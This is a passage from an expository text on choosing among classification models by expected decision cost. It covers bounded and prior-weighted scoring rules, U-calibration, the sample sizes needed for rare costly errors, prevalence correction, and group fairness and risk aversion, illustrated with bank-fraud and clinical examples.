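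The bounded score is also a reply to Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, who argued in 2017 that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinical use because it averages over cost ratios no doctor would accept. They preferred net benefit at specific thresholds such as 5%, 10% and 20%. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism of averaging over the full range but not the conclusion. When they repeated the original comparison, the bounded score ranked the models much as net benefit at 5% did, except where net benefit varied a lot between thresholds.

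One could instead average net benefit over the range, but Flores and colleagues argue that this average is hard to interpret when patients' preferences differ. Suppose two men both rate the harm of an untreated prostate cancer as 1, but one rates the harm of treatment's side effects as 0.1 and the other as 0.5. Treating a cancer then gains the first man 0.9 and the second 0.5. Net benefit counts both gains as 1, while the Brier score uses 0.9 and 0.5. This argument assumes that treatment is as burdensome for the sick as for the healthy, a limitation Flores and colleagues acknowledge.

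A tester needs only two limits to use a bounded score, but people may disagree about those too. In the tamoxifen example, the ranking stays the same under moderate changes to the limits but reverses as the range widens towards 0 to 1. The score also leaves out whatever happens outside the limits. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.9% and 0.0001% get the same score, so the score is a poor guide for a user whose threshold is below the lower limit.

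### Weighting the possible costs

A uniform average treats all ratios within the range as equally likely and any ratio outside it as impossible. Schneider and colleagues propose specifying a probability distribution for the costs, called a prior, and averaging each model's cost over it. Their default for yes-or-no decisions is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, whose density is proportional to c(1 − c)⁹. Its most likely value is c = 0.1, which corresponds to a ratio of 9:1. The median ratio is 5.8:1, and 90% of the probability lies between 1.7:1 and 29:1.

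With this prior, model B's average cost is about 17% lower than D's, which reverses the Brier score's ranking. But the prior puts only about 2% of its weight on ratios above 50:1, no more than the Brier score does. It suits an ordinary medical or commercial decision better than the bank's.

Schneider and colleagues trained ten models on each of five datasets and repeated the test 100 times. They measured how closely each metric's ranking of the models matched the ranking by actual decision costs, again on a scale from −1 to 1. The medians for the five datasets average 0.71 for the prior-weighted metric, 0.61 for log loss, 0.58 for the Brier score, 0.48 for accuracy and 0.39 for expected calibration error. The prior-weighted metric had an advantage because the researchers drew the costs in the test from the same prior that defined the metric.

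They therefore also tested it with costs drawn from other priors, moving the most likely value of c from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The metric remained among the best, even at 0.9, where false alarms are usually the worse error. It also did best in a test on credit applications, in which each customer had different costs. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the models being compared. If one model is better at nearly every cost ratio, it will rank first under almost any prior. The costs of models B and D, however, cross at 4:1, so D would rank higher under a prior centred on equal costs and B would rank higher under one centred on 9:1.

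The approach worked less well when the task was to select a fixed number of cases. The metric designed for that task had an average agreement of only 0.37, and on one dataset it was slightly negative. Schneider and colleagues suggest that picking the top 1% may have been so easy on some datasets that all the models succeeded.

They recommend basing the most likely value on an expert's judgment, such as that a miss is typically ten times as bad as a false alarm, and then checking whether the extremes of the distribution are believable. They advise against tuning the prior on data, because that could select the prior that most favors a particular model. Somebody could also do this on purpose, so they want testers to publish the prior along with results for alternatives. Flores and colleagues argue that practitioners can't easily say how spread out a beta distribution should be, so they prefer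 two limits. But a uniform range is also a prior, as Schneider and colleagues point out, so the choice depends mainly on which kind of question an expert can answer.

### Forecasts for any user

A forecaster who serves the public may not want to guess its users' costs. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider forecasts of yes-or-no events when the forecaster doesn't know what users gain or lose by acting on them. They measure a user's regret, which is how much worse the user did with these forecasts than with the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any scoring rule whose scores stay within set limits.

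They prove that optimising one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for every user. Low regret for every user also doesn't require ordinary calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives half of the events a probability of 10% and the other half 90%, but the true figures are 5% and 95%. A user with a threshold between 10% and 90% makes the right decision every time. A user with a threshold below 10% always acts, and one with a threshold above 90% never does. Those are the best fixed policies for these users, because half of all the events happen. So no user has any regret, even though the forecasts are miscalibrated.

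Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose total regret over T forecasts grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. This matches the best possible rate for a single scoring rule, and methods that aim for ordinary calibration provably can't achieve it.

The guarantee requires no cost estimate, but it helps little in choosing between models. Regret is measured against an unchanging forecast, so a model that gives every payment a 5% chance of fraud has no regret if 5% of payments are fraudulent. B and D also have no regret because both are calibrated, even though D's errors cost nearly three times as much as B's at the bank's prices. Schneider and colleagues make a related point about later work on calibration for decisions, such as Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). That work guarantees that users' losses stay within some tolerance.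 If two models differ by less than the tolerance, the guarantee can't show which is better. It is more useful for training or correcting a forecaster than for ranking several.

### How many cases a cost estimate needs

Even when everyone agrees on the costs, a test may be too small to measure the expected cost. Suppose a model makes a costly miss once in 1,000 cases. A test of 10,000 cases will contain about 10 misses, with a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2. If misses account for nearly all of the cost, the estimated cost has a standard error of about 32%. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 misses, or 100,000 cases. Even if a test of 10,000 cases found no misses, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 3 in 10,000.

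Estimating accuracy takes far less data than estimating expected cost. Suppose the same model also makes a false alarm in 4.9% of cases, so its error rate is 5%. On 10,000 cases, the error rate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, which is 4% of its value. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the standard error of the expected cost is 16% of its value. Measuring the cost as precisely as the error rate would then take about 14 times as many cases. At a ratio of 500:1, it would take about 44 times as many, and a few misses would account for most of the total cost, so data on the other errors would do little to make the estimate more precise.

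Testers can reduce the problem by stratified sampling, which means deliberately including more of the rare cases. Suppose 1% of posts on a website are harmful and a model misses a tenth of them. A random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 harmful posts, so the miss rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A sample of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless posts reduces that to 0.4 points. The tester then combines the two error rates using the true share of harmful posts:

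expected cost = π × miss rate × C_FN + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × C_FP.

Finding 5,000 harmful posts is difficult. If they all come from user reports or an older model's flags, the sample will lack the posts that nobody noticed, which are probably the ones a new model is most likely to miss. Any error in π also carries over proportionally to the estimated cost of misses, so overstating π by a tenth makes that estimate a tenth too high.

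A tester who only needs to compare two models can save money by labelling only the cases on which they disagree. When both models block a payment or both let it through, the cost is the same for each, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. If the models disagree on 2% of a million payments, the tester can estimate the difference in cost by labelling a random sample of those 20,000.

Reporting each type of error separately, with its own margin of error, also lets readers apply their own costs and prevalence and see how uncertain the result is. They can't do this with a single figure for expected cost. If a model misses 10 of 100 harmful posts, for example, a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 6% to 17%.

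These margins cover only sampling error. Xu ran the same open-weight model through two hosting services, with the same prompts and claims, and got different verdicts on 22% of the claims. The rate of one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence was 48% on one service and 39% on the other. The labels may also be wrong. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one would have kept the "conflicting" label on three and the other on two, with no overlap. If the most expensive error depends on a label that reviewers disagree about, a larger sample won't make its cost much clearer.

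### Correcting for prevalence

Benchmarks often contain a much higher share of difficult or harmful cases than real use does. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the tester can correct the cost by putting the prevalence in real use into the formula above. Bounded scores need a correction too, because Flores and colleagues assume that prevalence is the same in testing and use.

Claims with conflicting evidence made up 53% of Xu's 285 claims, but only 7.6% (38 of 500) of the AVeriTeC development set that Xu drew on. Reweighting the results to match that set reverses the comparison, and the plain panel beats the two-step check with every set of points. With the mildest points, the plain panel scores about +0.2 per claim and the two-step check about −0.2. The two-step check makes fewer errors on conflicting claims but wrongly labels more of the other claims "conflicting", so it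 does worse overall when few claims are conflicting. The assumed share of conflicting claims therefore matters more here than the choice to penalize the two one-sided errors equally.

A model's probabilities also need correcting before anyone applies a threshold to them. If prevalence changes from π to π′, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose fraud falls from 5% of the bank's payments to 0.5%. Correcting for this change cuts the odds of fraud to about a tenth, so model D's 2.6% estimate becomes about 0.25%. Without the correction, D's estimates all stay above the bank's 2% threshold, so it blocks every payment, at a cost of $9,950 per thousand payments. With the correction, it blocks only the frauds to which it assigns a high probability, and its errors cost $1,250 per thousand.

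The bank may not know the new prevalence, because labels arrive late. It can estimate it from the share of payments that a model flags:

π′ = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(hit rate − false-alarm rate).

This works badly for rare events. Model B's false-alarm rate of 8.4% comes from 950 good payments, so its standard error is 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the fraud rate of 0.5%. The bank would need a much larger sample of good payments for the estimate to be useful.

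Both corrections also assume that frauds and good payments still look the way they used to and only their proportions have changed. If criminals adopt a new method, the hit rate changes too, and the bank needs fresh labelled cases.

### Whose costs count

Even if the costs were known exactly, one could still object that the people who set the price of an error may not be the ones who suffer from it. The bank's $10 for a blocked payment covers staff time, fees and lost goodwill, but not the harm to a customer whose rent is late as a result. If a wrong block also costs the customer $200, its full cost is $210 and the ratio falls from 50:1 to 2.4:1, which is below the break-even ratio of 3:1 and makes model A the better choice. Pricing diagnostic errors by malpractice payments has the same fault, because it leaves out patients who never sue.

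The usual reply is to include everyone's losses in the cost matrix. That completes the calculation, but it doesn't make the bank care about the customer's $200. A regulator or a contract may have to set the price of that loss, or customers may need a say in it. Publishing the bank's own cost and the customers' cost separately helps, because anyone can then see when the two favour different models.

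Another objection is that an average doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose 100 of the 950 good payments come from recent immigrants, and model B wrongly blocks 40 of these among its 80 wrong blocks. The total cost is $3,300, the same as if B's mistakes were spread evenly. But B blocks 40% of this group's good payments and under 5% of everyone else's. Schneider and colleagues warn that their own metrics can select a model that does well on average and badly for a minority.

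Reporting costs by group reveals the problem. The bank can also assign a higher cost to blocking people who have no other account, or set a constraint, such as rejecting any model that blocks more than 10% of any group's good payments. With a constraint, the bank doesn't have to set a price on unfairness, but its choice of model still implies one. If the cheapest model that meets the limit costs $1,200 more than B and wrongly blocks 30 fewer of these customers, the bank is paying $40 to avoid wrongly blocking each one. The sampling problem is worse for small groups. A test with only five frauds in a group gives almost no information about how often the model misses fraud there.

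The third objection is that some decision-makers should avoid rare disasters even if this raises the average cost. Suppose one model's errors cost a clinic a steady $100,000 a year. A second model's errors cost nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $9 million in the remaining year, an average of $90,000 a year. The second model has the lower expected cost, but a $9 million loss might close the clinic.

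Decision theory handles this with a risk-averse utility, which makes each further dollar of loss count for more than the last. A common version converts an uncertain loss into the certain loss that would be equally bad:

equivalent loss = R × ln(average of e^(loss/R)),

where R is larger for organisations that can bear more risk. If R is $10 million, the second model's errors are as bad as a certain loss of $145,000, so the clinic should choose the first. For a hospital chain with an R of $100 million, the figure is about $94,000, and the second model is slightly better.

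The harm of one error may depend on how many others happen with it, so adding up a fixed cost per error can misstate the total. The total harm from a thousand unrelated mistakes is fairly predictable. But if a bank's model fails to recognise a new kind of fraud, it may miss every instance on the same day, and other banks that use the model will miss them too. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain such an event, so testers have to look for such failures deliberately, for example by inventing new frauds, and then judge how likely they are.
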